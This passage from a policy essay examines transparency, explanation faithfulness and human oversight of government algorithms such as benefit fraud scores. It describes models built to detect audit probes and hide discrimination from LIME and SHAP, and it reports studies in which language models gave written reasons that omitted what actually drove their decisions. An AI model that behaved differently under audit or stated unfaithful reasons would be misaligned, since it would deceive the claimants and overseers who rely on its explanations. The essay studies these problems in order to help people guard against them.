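The judges also explained why a description of how BOSCO works was not enough. BOSCO is supposed to translate the eligibility rules into code, and only the code shows whether it does so exactly. A specification can correctly state that widows qualify while the program still refuses them. Because the program gives applicants no reasons, they are less likely to notice an error, and the program then repeats it automatically.

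The Tribunal Supremo held that a description was not enough for Civio, although the Court of Justice had held earlier the same year that a formula was too hard for CK to understand. The two judgments are consistent, because CK needed to contest one decision and Civio wanted to examine all of a system's decisions.

The BOSCO case will help less with a fraud score bought from a vendor. The vendor has a commercial interest that the Spanish government lacked, and a machine-learning model's code reveals little without the numbers learned during training. Canada's rules partly account for this difference. Departments must generally release custom code that the government owns. They need not publish proprietary software, but they can authorise outsiders to review it. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* describes six years of litigation, so enforcing a right to obtain the code on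 request is also very slow.

Agencies that look for fraud can also defend secrecy on the grounds that claimants who know the criteria may learn to avoid them. This is partly reasonable. If the score never flags claims under $400, the agency should fix that weakness before it publishes the threshold. But secrecy can also hide discrimination. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that 25 organisations are asking for a ban on the scoring algorithm used by Cnaf, the French family benefits agency. They say the algorithm targets the most disadvantaged. Cnaf introduced a new model in early 2026 and has set up an ethics committee that includes users' associations.

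In their court filing, La Quadrature du Net and the other claimants point out that Cnaf published a new version of its algorithm on 15 January 2026, yet five days later was still defending the secrecy of the disputed system's code. This makes it hard to believe that fraud checks generally require secrecy, though it does not prove that publication is harmless. Publication is not yet routine in France. At a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, a speaker for Odap, a group that tracks public algorithms, said that opacity persisted despite the 2016 law.

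### Two letters to a claimant

Suppose the fraud score repeats Michigan's mistake of averaging wages over a whole quarter, and flags a woman who lost her job and claimed benefits from 12 February. A caseworker stops her payments. The agency could write:

> We have suspended your benefit. An advanced risk-assessment system analysed your claim using many factors, including your employment, address and bank details, and found a high risk of fraud. We cannot give further details because the system is confidential. You may appeal within 30 days.

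This letter mentions the system and the right to appeal, but leaves the woman guessing which fact counted against her. She might send proof of her address. It is also misleading, since most of the score's flags fall on honest people. A better letter would read:

> On 20 April we stopped your weekly payment of $300 because we think you may have worked while you were claiming. A computer program picked out your claim for checking. It compares claims with past cases and cannot tell whether anyone has committed fraud. About three in four of the claims it picks out are honest. It picked out yours mainly because your employer reported paying you $6,000 between January and March but did not say in which weeks you worked. If the report had shown that you stopped work before 12 February, the program would not have picked out your claim. The caseworker named below then read your file and stopped the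 payment because the file contained no weekly payslips. If you had stopped work by 12 February, you can send us your last payslip or a letter from your employer. You can also ask for a review by 20 May. The reviewer will not see the program's score.

The second letter gives the woman one fact to dispute and explains how to dispute it. It covers most of what Canada's directive and the Court of Justice require, although under French law she could also ask for the weights. It does not reveal any threshold that would help a fraudster.

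The letter also makes the decision look rather bad, because the agency stopped someone's income over a missing document it could have asked for first. A caseworker who has to write that explanation may well phone the person instead. The laws rarely mention this advantage of requiring explanations.

To write this letter truthfully, the agency must have kept the data and the model version that produced the score, and must be able to rerun the model with a different date. The agency also needs a sound way to identify the "main reason", and some available methods are unreliable.

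### Explainability before launch, or accuracy and a good appeal?

The best argument for requiring explainability before launch is that an agency can rarely add it later. By the time the first claimant asks for reasons, the agency has chosen the model, signed the contract and decided which records to keep. Tests cannot replace reasons, because they measure errors across many claims and don't identify a problem with one person's claim, such as a missing payslip. In Idaho, the formula's defects came out only after a court forced the state to disclose it.

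A right to appeal also does little for people who do not use it. Michigan's larger review covered only people who had not appealed, and the agency reversed most of the fraud findings against them. Clear reasons for the findings might have led some of them to appeal, though nobody can tell how many.

The opposing argument is that an explanation does not correct a mistake. Suppose a vendor offers a less explainable model that finds just as much fraud but flags 3% of honest claims instead of 5%. Out of 98,000 honest claimants, it would spare 1,960 an investigation that a letter of explanation would not prevent. An explanation also leaves the claimant to find the error, when they may be ill or short of money. A good appeal does not need to explain the model, because the reviewer can ignore the score, look at the payslips and decide again.

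The second argument is convincing when the score only selects which claims to investigate and the agency must then prove its case with other evidence. The claimant needs to see that evidence, while the inner workings of the score matter mainly to regulators and campaigners looking for discrimination. The argument fails when the score is itself the reason for the decision. The Houston teachers had no record comparable to a payslip to set against their scores, so on appeal they could only have challenged a calculation that nobody would show them. A system whose scores are used as the reason for decisions should be explainable before anyone approves it.

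Before launch, a signatory can test whether the explanation gives claimants a fact they can dispute. Staff could take thirty flagged claims from the trial, write the letter each claimant would receive, and show the letters to people outside the project. If those readers cannot name the fact they would dispute, the signatory should allow the score to determine the order in which caseworkers review claims, but forbid them to cite it as a reason for stopping a payment.

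## Can a technical explanation be relied on?

The better of the two letters to the claimant named one main reason for the flag. Whether that reason is true depends on how the agency derived it from the model. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model behaved in that case, and plausible if it seems reasonable to a reader. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that in legal settings, a plausible but unfaithful explanation can hide biased or arbitrary patterns behind reasoning that appears principled. A claimant can judge only plausibility, so the agency has to test for faithfulness before it sends the letter.

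### Three ways to explain a score

The agency can avoid the problem by using a model simple enough to read, such as a points score. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. A 20-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, gets one point for age and one for the arrests, and two points mean a risk of 73.1%. A machine-learning algorithm chose the five lines of the score and the points for each, but anyone can add up the points. The points are the model, so there is no separate explanation that could be wrong.

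A counterfactual gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have altered the result. The better letter used one about the date the woman stopped work, and the agency can check it by changing that date and running the model again.

Counterfactual explanations are difficult to rely on because several may be true at once. Suppose the program flags any claim that scores above 50. A claimant scores 60 because her employer reported her wages without dates and she has just opened a bank account. She would have scored 30 with only the undated wages, 20 with only the new account and 10 with neither. The agency could truthfully write that dated wages would have prevented the flag, or that an older bank account would have. Only the wage explanation prompts her to look for a payslip. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that no procedure can produce a single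 counterfactual that is enough to contest a decision, and suggests letting people put their own "what if" questions to the model. They would still need to know what to ask, and a fraudster could use the same service to find the threshold.

A post-hoc attribution gives each input a share of the result. A separate program works out the shares by altering the inputs and recording how the output changes, so the program can be applied to a model that nobody can read. Two especially common methods are LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, a concept from game theory.

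### Dividing a score between two inputs

The Shapley value of an input is the average amount it adds to the score, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added. With two inputs there are only two orders:

| Order | A (undated wages) adds | B (new bank account) adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 20 (from 10 to 30) | 30 (from 30 to 60) |
| B, then A | 40 (from 20 to 60) | 10 (from 10 to 20) |
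| Average | 30 | 20 |

A therefore receives 30 points and B receives 20. Together they account for the 50-point difference between the claimant's score and that of someone with neither.

If the claimant supplied the dates, her score would fall by 40, from 60 to 20, rather than by the 30 she might expect from these figures. A alone adds 20 points and B alone adds 10. The other 20 points arise only when both are present, and the method splits those points equally between them.

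This split can change the reasons a person receives. US lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing them. In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 to each of the combined factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. But correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the applicant could not tell from the notice.

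Shapley values also depend on the baseline, which is the case the program compares the claimant with. The table compares her with someone who has neither A nor B. If the agency instead compares her with someone whose wages are also undated but whose account is old, A gets 0 and B gets 30. If it compares her with someone who has dated wages but also has a new account, A gets 40 and B gets 0. Each result is a correct answer to a different question, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says of baselines in general. For credit refusals, Shanklin and colleagues favour a baseline close to the approval threshold, since applicants want to know where they fell short. The equivalent for the fraud score would be a claim that narrowly avoided being flagged.

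Correlated inputs cause further trouble. Suppose a different model uses only whether people do seasonal work, and gives seasonal workers 50 points and everyone else 10. Half of all claimants do seasonal work. All of them were born abroad, and nobody else was. A seasonal worker scores 20 points above the average of 30. If the program varies each input separately, it attributes all 20 points to seasonal work and none to birthplace. If it fills in missing inputs from whatever usually occurs together in the records, each fact can be inferred from the other, and the program attributes 10 points to each.

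*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) calls varying the inputs separately "true to the model" and following the records "true to the data". *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that an auditor may want credit split between correlated inputs, because this can reveal that a model relies indirectly on a protected trait. But it would be false to tell the seasonal worker that the model used her birthplace. Rudin accuses the news organisation ProPublica of a similar mistake. Its journalists built a formula to approximate COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Because their formula used race, they inferred that COMPAS did too.

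### Hiding a protected trait, and finding it again

A vendor could exploit these weaknesses. LIME and SHAP test a model with artificial cases, many of which look unlike real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, trained a detector to recognise the artificial cases. They then built models that judged real cases only by race or sex, but switched to an irrelevant input whenever the detector spotted an artificial case. LIME ranked the irrelevant input first in every case tested on two crime datasets, one about defendants and one about whole communities, and in 91% of cases on German credit data. Against SHAP, the trick worked in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset, although the models built to fool SHAP matched the original discriminatory decisions only 75% to 91% of the time. The experiment did not show that any vendor does this, but it did show that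 an innocuous explanation is weak evidence that a model does not discriminate.

Explanations can also conflict when nobody is cheating. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. When the researchers tested six methods on four datasets, the explanations often differed on which inputs mattered most, in what order and in which direction. They also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either chose by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. Some of these conflicts may only reflect different baselines, but a claimant who receives a single explanation cannot know whether another method would have given a different one.

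Recent work confirms both problems and offers partial remedies. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) used four methods to explain one diabetes prediction. SHAP counted the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while LIME counted it as evidence for diabetes. They also rebuilt Slack and colleagues' deceptive models and used them to test a new check called AXE. It takes the input that an explanation ranks first, finds real cases with similar values for that input, and checks whether those cases predict the model's decision. AXE uses no artificial cases, so it does not trigger the detector that deceptive models use to spot them. AXE picked the true explanation in all ten tests, while two older checks, taken together, failed half the time.

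AXE would probably do worse on a real fraud score, which may combine dozens of inputs, than on the deceptive models, which relied on a single trait. AXE also gives higher scores to inputs that predict the output, so it could hardly distinguish seasonal work from foreign birth in the example above. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) reports that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detect hidden bias substantially better than either method alone. A review, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), nonetheless concludes that what any post-hoc method can guarantee is limited. An agency that suspects deception needs to inspect the model itself.

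For honest models, researchers can now measure how much an explanation leaves out. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) turned explanations into formulas and tested how well the formulas reproduced each model's output on new cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect, SHAP averaged 0.80 and LIME 0.54 over 13 datasets. An agency cannot assume its own result will be near the average. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP failed a faithfulness test in 6% of cases on Californian housing data and 26% on wine data.

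### Should the model be readable in the first place?

Rudin thinks governments should stop trying to explain opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. An explanation that matched a model perfectly could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and people cannot tell whether the one they are given is wrong in their case. This is a strong objection to explanations that imitate a whole model, but a weaker one to a counterfactual, which can be exactly true of one claim even though it leaves a lot out.

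Rudin also denies that opaque models are usually more accurate when the data are well-organised records. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, but on data from one Florida county, three short rules based on age, sex and past offences had similar error rates. Simple models also prevent data-entry mistakes because they need fewer inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain at least one error.

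Later evidence on accuracy is mixed. In Selbæk and Hammer's tests, opaque models ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 91.7% of the time on average, against 90.0% for a simpler model that adds up one curve per input. They conclude that an opaque model with good explanations may be the better choice. However, *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes research in real policy settings that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and found that simple models were not inherently more explainable. An agency should therefore not assume that a model is clear to caseworkers because its designers call it readable. According to Koike's *BAM* (2026), some supposedly transparent models have curves too irregular for practitioners to check against what they know. Koike's smoother versions were about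 as accurate as standard additive models on six datasets.

How much a gap of 1.7 percentage points matters depends on how many honest people the agency would wrongly flag. Rudin's more modest proposal is that anyone who introduces an opaque model should have to report how accurate a readable one would be, which would at least make the choice between them visible. A signatory can ask for that comparison before any law requires it.

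Readable models are harder to build for text and images. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that neural networks generally do best where data are plentiful, while additive models remain competitive on data arranged in tables. Nobody can write a short points score for the pixels of an X-ray. Rudin argues that designers can build some readability into image models without losing accuracy, and that the usual alternative, a map meant to show which parts of an image the network used, explains little. For one photograph of a husky, the map explaining the label "husky" was almost identical to the map explaining the label "flute".

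A benefits agency can often avoid the choice. It could use a language model to find the last day of work in an employer's letter, have a caseworker confirm the date, and then use it in a readable score. The opaque part of the system would then produce a fact that a person can check.

### A language model's written reasons

Letting the language model both assess the claim and write the reasons is riskier. The model generates both as text, and nothing guarantees that the stated reasons led to the answer, even if someone asks it for "the real reason." *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a shortcut in which something in the question determines the answer directly, while the written reasoning only looks relevant.

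*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 downloadable models on 498 multiple-choice questions and slipped in hints, such as a user's preferred answer. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged its influence in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Earlier tests had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A cruder keyword count found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers. An agency that keeps only the final answer may therefore lose the most revealing part of the record. The rates depend heavily on how researchers judge an acknowledgement, and results from exam questions may not carry over to benefit claims.

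In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to make decisions on loans, job interviews and university places, which are closer to government work. They changed one detail of each application at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. Where the decision changed, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of cases. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it called the applicant's debt a decisive problem when it rejected one, but said the applicant's strengths outweighed the same level of debt when it approved the other.

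A caseworker who read either answer alone would find nothing wrong with it. The bias shows up only across many pairs, so the agency has to test many to find it. The written reasons may still be useful as a list of things to check. If one reason is that a file contains no payslips, the caseworker can check the file. If the caseworker then stops the payment because the payslips are missing, the agency can truthfully give that as the reason for the caseworker's decision, but not for the model's recommendation.

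### What a signatory can certify

It is easy to certify that a system produces an explanation for every flag, but all the misleading explanations described above would meet that standard. A signatory should certify that somebody tested the explanations for faithfulness, and state how and with what result. For the fraud score, the statement might read:

> In May we checked 300 letters about flagged claims, using version 4 of the model. We corrected the fact named in each letter and ran the model again. The flag disappeared in 294 cases. In the other six, correcting the fact given as the reason did not remove the flag.

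Somebody has to choose the test, because reasonable tests can give conflicting results. Suppose everyone starts with 10 points. Undated wages or a new bank account adds 40, but having both adds no more than having one. A recent change of address adds 10, so a claimant with all three scores 60. One common test keeps only the fact named in the explanation and measures how much of the score remains. It ranks wages above the address, because wages alone give 50 and the address alone gives 20. Another test removes the named fact and measures how far the score falls. It ranks the address above wages, because removing the address lowers the score to 50, while removing the wages leaves it at 60, since the new account still adds 40. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, and argue that the choice of test must follow from the explanation's purpose.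 A letter that tells people what to correct needs the test that removes the fact.

The agency should also check that the measures it uses to judge explanations can detect bad ones. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and tested whether five established quality measures detected the damage. Two did so reliably. A third measure scored explanations with scrambled values above the originals about 65% of the time, and the remaining two usually scored the damaged version higher. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) proposes a single "Trust Score" for explanations. A signatory should ask for the separate results behind that score, even though a single number is easier to put on a certificate.

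As with error rates, the agency should report the results for each group separately. Six wrong letters out of 300 would be much more serious if all six had gone to the 30 seasonal workers in the sample. A retrained model needs a new test even if its accuracy has not changed, because it may reach the same scores for different reasons.

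## Do reviewers and signatories catch errors?

A faithful explanation protects a claimant only if the caseworker notices when something is wrong. An agency defending the fraud score will probably point out that a person checks every flag. Researchers have tested such checks in online experiments and in a few real courts and agencies, with mostly discouraging results. Hardly anyone has tested whether the officials who approve systems catch errors.

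### What 41 policies expect of a reviewer

Of the 41 policies in Green's survey, 23 are laws or bills, eight are guidance, and ten concern controversial risk tools used in American courts and child welfare. Green sorted them by what they require of the human.

Twenty laws restrict decisions made "solely" by a computer. The best known is Article 22 of the GDPR. An agency can often avoid such a rule by having someone click "confirm". Many of these laws also let people ask for a human review afterwards but, like an appeal, a review helps only those who ask for it.

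Fourteen policies, including Canada's directive, emphasise the reviewer's freedom to disagree with the algorithm. Green objects that people often use this freedom badly. Police in London judged three times as many face-recognition matches to be correct as actually were. American judges override risk tools, but often to detain people the tools recommended releasing.

The last seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of them defines the word precisely, but together they suggest three conditions: the reviewer can override the system, understands it, and weighs all the relevant information. Green finds that agencies usually let reviewers override the system already, but that this has not led to better decisions. He finds that the other two conditions are either unlikely to help or very hard to achieve.

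The override rate is a poor measure of how well people check a computer's decisions, though some of the guidance treats frequent agreement with the computer as a sign that the human check is a formality. Suppose two teams of caseworkers each clear half of the fraud score's 6,500 flags. One team picks at random, so it clears 2,450 honest claimants and 800 fraudsters. The other clears 3,250 honest claimants and no fraudsters. Both teams have an override rate of 50%, but only the second does better than chance.

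### The moral crumple zone

Green also found that requiring human review can make a bad system seem acceptable. Austria's employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helped decide what support jobseekers received. When critics attacked the algorithm, the service called it just a "second opinion".

The Wisconsin Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 2016. It let judges consult COMPAS scores when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion, and upheld Eric Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed it even without the score. Where scores do change sentences, someone needs to show that judges can recognise the bad ones, and Green finds little evidence that they can.

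When such a system fails, the nearest human operator tends to take the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation that chose it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Green describes a case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false face-recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. The investigators made mistakes, but their superiors had chosen to give them that system.

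A certificate could create a second crumple zone if the official who signs it had little say in choosing the system.

### Deferring to the computer

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less carefully as a result. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a caseworker stops a payment because of a flag, even though a payslip in the file explains the flag. In an error of omission, the caseworker overlooks an obviously forged document because the system did not flag the claim.

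Simple rules, like machine learning, can have this effect. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a public register's entry for Avola, a tool that applies legal rules to help caseworkers. According to the register, caseworkers have the final say, which the study calls "a comforting but shaky reassurance". Caseworkers may trust Avola too much because it seems only to apply the law. The study did not measure whether they do, but Michigan's wage-averaging rule shows that a simple rule can be badly wrong.

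People can also follow advice mainly when it fits what they already believe. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested both tendencies in the Netherlands by giving people a prediction about a teacher that conflicted with other evidence. Participants in the two experiments (605 and 904 people) did not follow an algorithm more than a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either an algorithm or an expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

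A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such selectivity. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to check childcare benefits, had made officials more alert. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it. Even if people trust computers no more than experts, they may not check either one properly.

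In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. One group decided alone, another had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a model that favoured men and Germans.

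The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. Even when a model's advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a computer's advice, rather than automation bias.

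But weak influence was enough to cause discrimination. Without advice, the participants slightly favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory one they favoured men. They did so even though the researchers had warned them that relying on this model could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each applicant's gender had affected the grade.

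People may defer much more when they have little else to go on. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which 528 people chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and names or affiliations signalled their race. When simulated AI advice favoured one race, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. This result may differ from the European one partly because advice is easy to follow when the candidates are otherwise equal. A caseworker with little information about a case is in much the same position.

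### Do risk scores improve human decisions?

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 members of the public to estimate how likely real American defendants were to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Each participant judged 25 defendants and could earn more by predicting accurately. Some participants also saw a risk score. The researchers knew what each defendant had done, so they could count how often participants wrongly predicted a missed court date or new arrest.

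| Who made the prediction | Share of defendants who caused no trouble but received a high-risk prediction |
|---|---|
| People without the score | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 10.1% |

The score improved people's predictions, but they would have done better to copy it. They could not tell when it was accurate, and those who were most confident in their own predictions tended to do worse. They also raised their estimate above the score for 30% of Black defendants, compared with 22% of white defendants, mostly because they gave extra weight to prior arrests and convictions that the score had already counted.

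These participants had little chance of beating the score, because they saw only the facts it used, plus race and gender. A caseworker can read a letter from an employer or phone the claimant. The experiment's findings therefore apply more to reviewers who only look at a dashboard than to those who investigate.

Green and Chen's second study, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, presented scores in several ways for pretrial release and loans. Nearly every version made people more accurate, but none enabled them to judge how reliable the score was or removed racial bias from how they used it.

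Better predictions may not lead to better decisions. A judge who knows the risk still has to decide how much risk justifies locking somebody up. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, separated prediction from decision in an experiment with 2,140 members of the public. Seeing a score improved participants' predictions, but it also changed how they weighed risk against other considerations. In decisions about government home-improvement loans, they became more cautious at every level of risk, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. In pretrial decisions, a similar shift widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. The fraud score could likewise make caseworkers give more weight to fraud and less to hardship, without anyone having decided to change the policy.

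The best field evidence comes from a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, randomly chose the hearings in which the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool that recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit.

When a judge imposes bail, the researchers cannot observe how that person would have behaved if released without it. Randomisation gets round this problem. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, and about 800 in each would behave well if released without bail. The judge releases 600 of those 800 in the group without the tool and 640 in the group with it. The judge has then demanded needless bail from 200 people without the tool and 160 with it. The researchers do not need to know the figure of 800, because the difference would be 40 whatever that figure was.

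In the real trial, which covered 1,891 hearings in the interim data, the judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation 70% of the time when the judge didn't see it and 76% of the time when the judge did. Seeing the recommendation therefore changed some decisions, but the judge made mistakes at about the same rate. The recommendations alone tended to do worse than the judge. The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%, and the tool more often recommended it for people who would have caused no trouble.

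Green and Chen found the opposite online, where the score beat the people. Experience may explain the difference, or the judge may have had information that the tool lacked. An agency therefore cannot assume that a person with a score will outperform either one alone. It could run a similar trial by giving caseworkers a mix of flagged and unflagged claims, hiding the score for a random half, and later investigating the claims fully to check the decisions.

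### When reviewers do catch mistakes

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. They see a score that predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. For a time, a technical fault caused some of the scores shown to be wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared these with the correct scores in a 2020 study and found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

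The screeners had a good chance of noticing a score based on faulty data, because it might clash with what the caller had said or with the family's records, which the screeners could look up. They would probably find it much harder to notice that scores were slightly too high for every poor family, since no single case would look strange.

Michigan reversed fraud findings about half as often when an investigator had taken part as when the computer had decided alone. The investigators may have prevented some mistakes, or the system may have sent them different kinds of cases.

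Explanations have a mixed record. Green cites experiments in which they did not help people use predictions better, and others in which they increased trust in wrong recommendations. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes Stanford research that found explanations can reduce over-reliance, but checking the explanation must be easier than doing the task unaided, and people must have a reason to check. An explanation such as "The employer's report has no dates" meets the first condition because a caseworker can look for a payslip in a minute, whereas a chart of 40 Shapley values does not meet it.

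Green reports that people use an algorithm better if they first reach a preliminary decision without it. For the fraud score, the caseworker could read the file and note any concerns before seeing the reason for the flag. This takes longer, which may be why software sold as a way to save time rarely works this way.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that provides a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware that they may rely too much on the output (automation bias), a risk few other laws mention. For some face-recognition systems, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although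 EU or national law can make exceptions for the police and border authorities. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These conditions are sensible, but making reviewers aware of automation bias is a weak remedy. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the computer's output. Giving reviewers the authority to override a system can also be ineffective. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

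*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong, and making sure that overrides don't harm the careers of reviewers whose managers count completed cases. An agency could also use such cases to test reviewers, by slipping 60 dummy claims with mistaken flags into caseworkers' normal queues and counting how many they clear. If they clear 33, or 55%, the signatory should expect about 2,200 of the 4,900 honest claimants whom the score flags to remain under suspicion after the human check. The queues also need some dummy frauds, because otherwise a caseworker who clears everything would appear to make no mistakes.

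The agency should repeat the test after a few months. Spatola reports that people relied more over time on tools that gave them direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors by those tools. A team that passes in its first week may be much less watchful after seeing a thousand scores that seemed right.

### How much checking can an agency afford?

At a conference in Washington in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because staff cuts had left too few resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would let AI agents work unsupervised only with minimal privileges, sound risk management and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans involved.

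Rojas was talking about AI agents and computer networks, where software can often detect a fault and a technician can reverse it. The argument does not apply as easily to benefits, because monitoring a network will not reveal that a claimant has missed a rent payment. But benefits agencies are also short of staff.

If a caseworker needs half an hour to check a flag properly, 6,500 flags take 3,250 hours, or roughly a year's work for two people. If the agency cuts one of the two posts, each flag gets 15 minutes. The impact assessment's statement that a human reviews every flag will still be true, but the test results from when there were two caseworkers will no longer apply. A signatory who cannot get the post back should reduce the number of claims the score flags. The agency will miss more fraud, but the remaining caseworker will have time to check each flag properly.

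### Does signing make an official more careful?

Researchers appear not to have tested whether officials who sign for a government algorithm find more faults than those who only read the file. The closest well-known research is about signatures and honesty, and its history gives reason for caution.

In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported a field experiment with a car insurer. Customers had to report their mileage and had a reason to understate it, because higher mileage could raise their premium. Those who signed a promise of honesty at the top of the form, before filling it in, reported driving about 10% more than those who signed at the bottom. Signing first seemed to make people more honest at no cost.

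In 2020 all five authors and two others published six more studies, with nearly 5,800 participants, which found no such benefit. In 2021 the research blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. Among other oddities, customers in the data were as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and none had driven more than 50,000. The journal retracted the 2012 article that September.

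A government therefore has no good reason to expect that moving the signature box to the top of the form will produce better certificates. The insurance experiment compared two positions for a signature and included no unsigned forms, so the retraction does not show that signatures are useless. It also does not affect the argument that a signature identifies who was responsible.

Later work suggests that a promise can help, depending on its wording. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people who played a tax game for money. Ten of the oaths raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the others made no clear difference. These results are weak evidence about certificates, because a taxpayer in the game knows the true income and decides whether to lie, whereas the fraud manager probably believes the assessment and may be wrong. Taking an oath would not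 help the manager discover that nobody tested the score on seasonal workers.

Company auditors are a closer comparison because they vouch for other people's work. In the late 2000s Britain began to require the partner in charge of an audit to sign the report in their own name. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li found in 2013 that several measures of audit quality then improved, although audits also became more expensive. American regulators later required firms to name the partner in a separate filing, and Lauren Cunningham and colleagues found little change in quality. Auditors are trained to examine accounts and can lose their licences. A personal signature may make a qualified person check harder, but it may not help someone who lacks the skill or time to check.

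A government could test fairly cheaply whether signing makes officials more likely to catch errors. It could give 200 officials a realistic assessment of the fraud score, with the results for seasonal workers left out. Half would have to sign it in their own names, and the other half would only have to comment. If the signers noticed the gap no more often than the others, the government would do better to spend its money on the independent reviewer whose comments the signatory reads.

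## How often is certification missing, waived or avoided?

None of the governments discussed here appears to publish a count of the algorithms it has put into use without the required approval, so outsiders have to estimate the number from other records.

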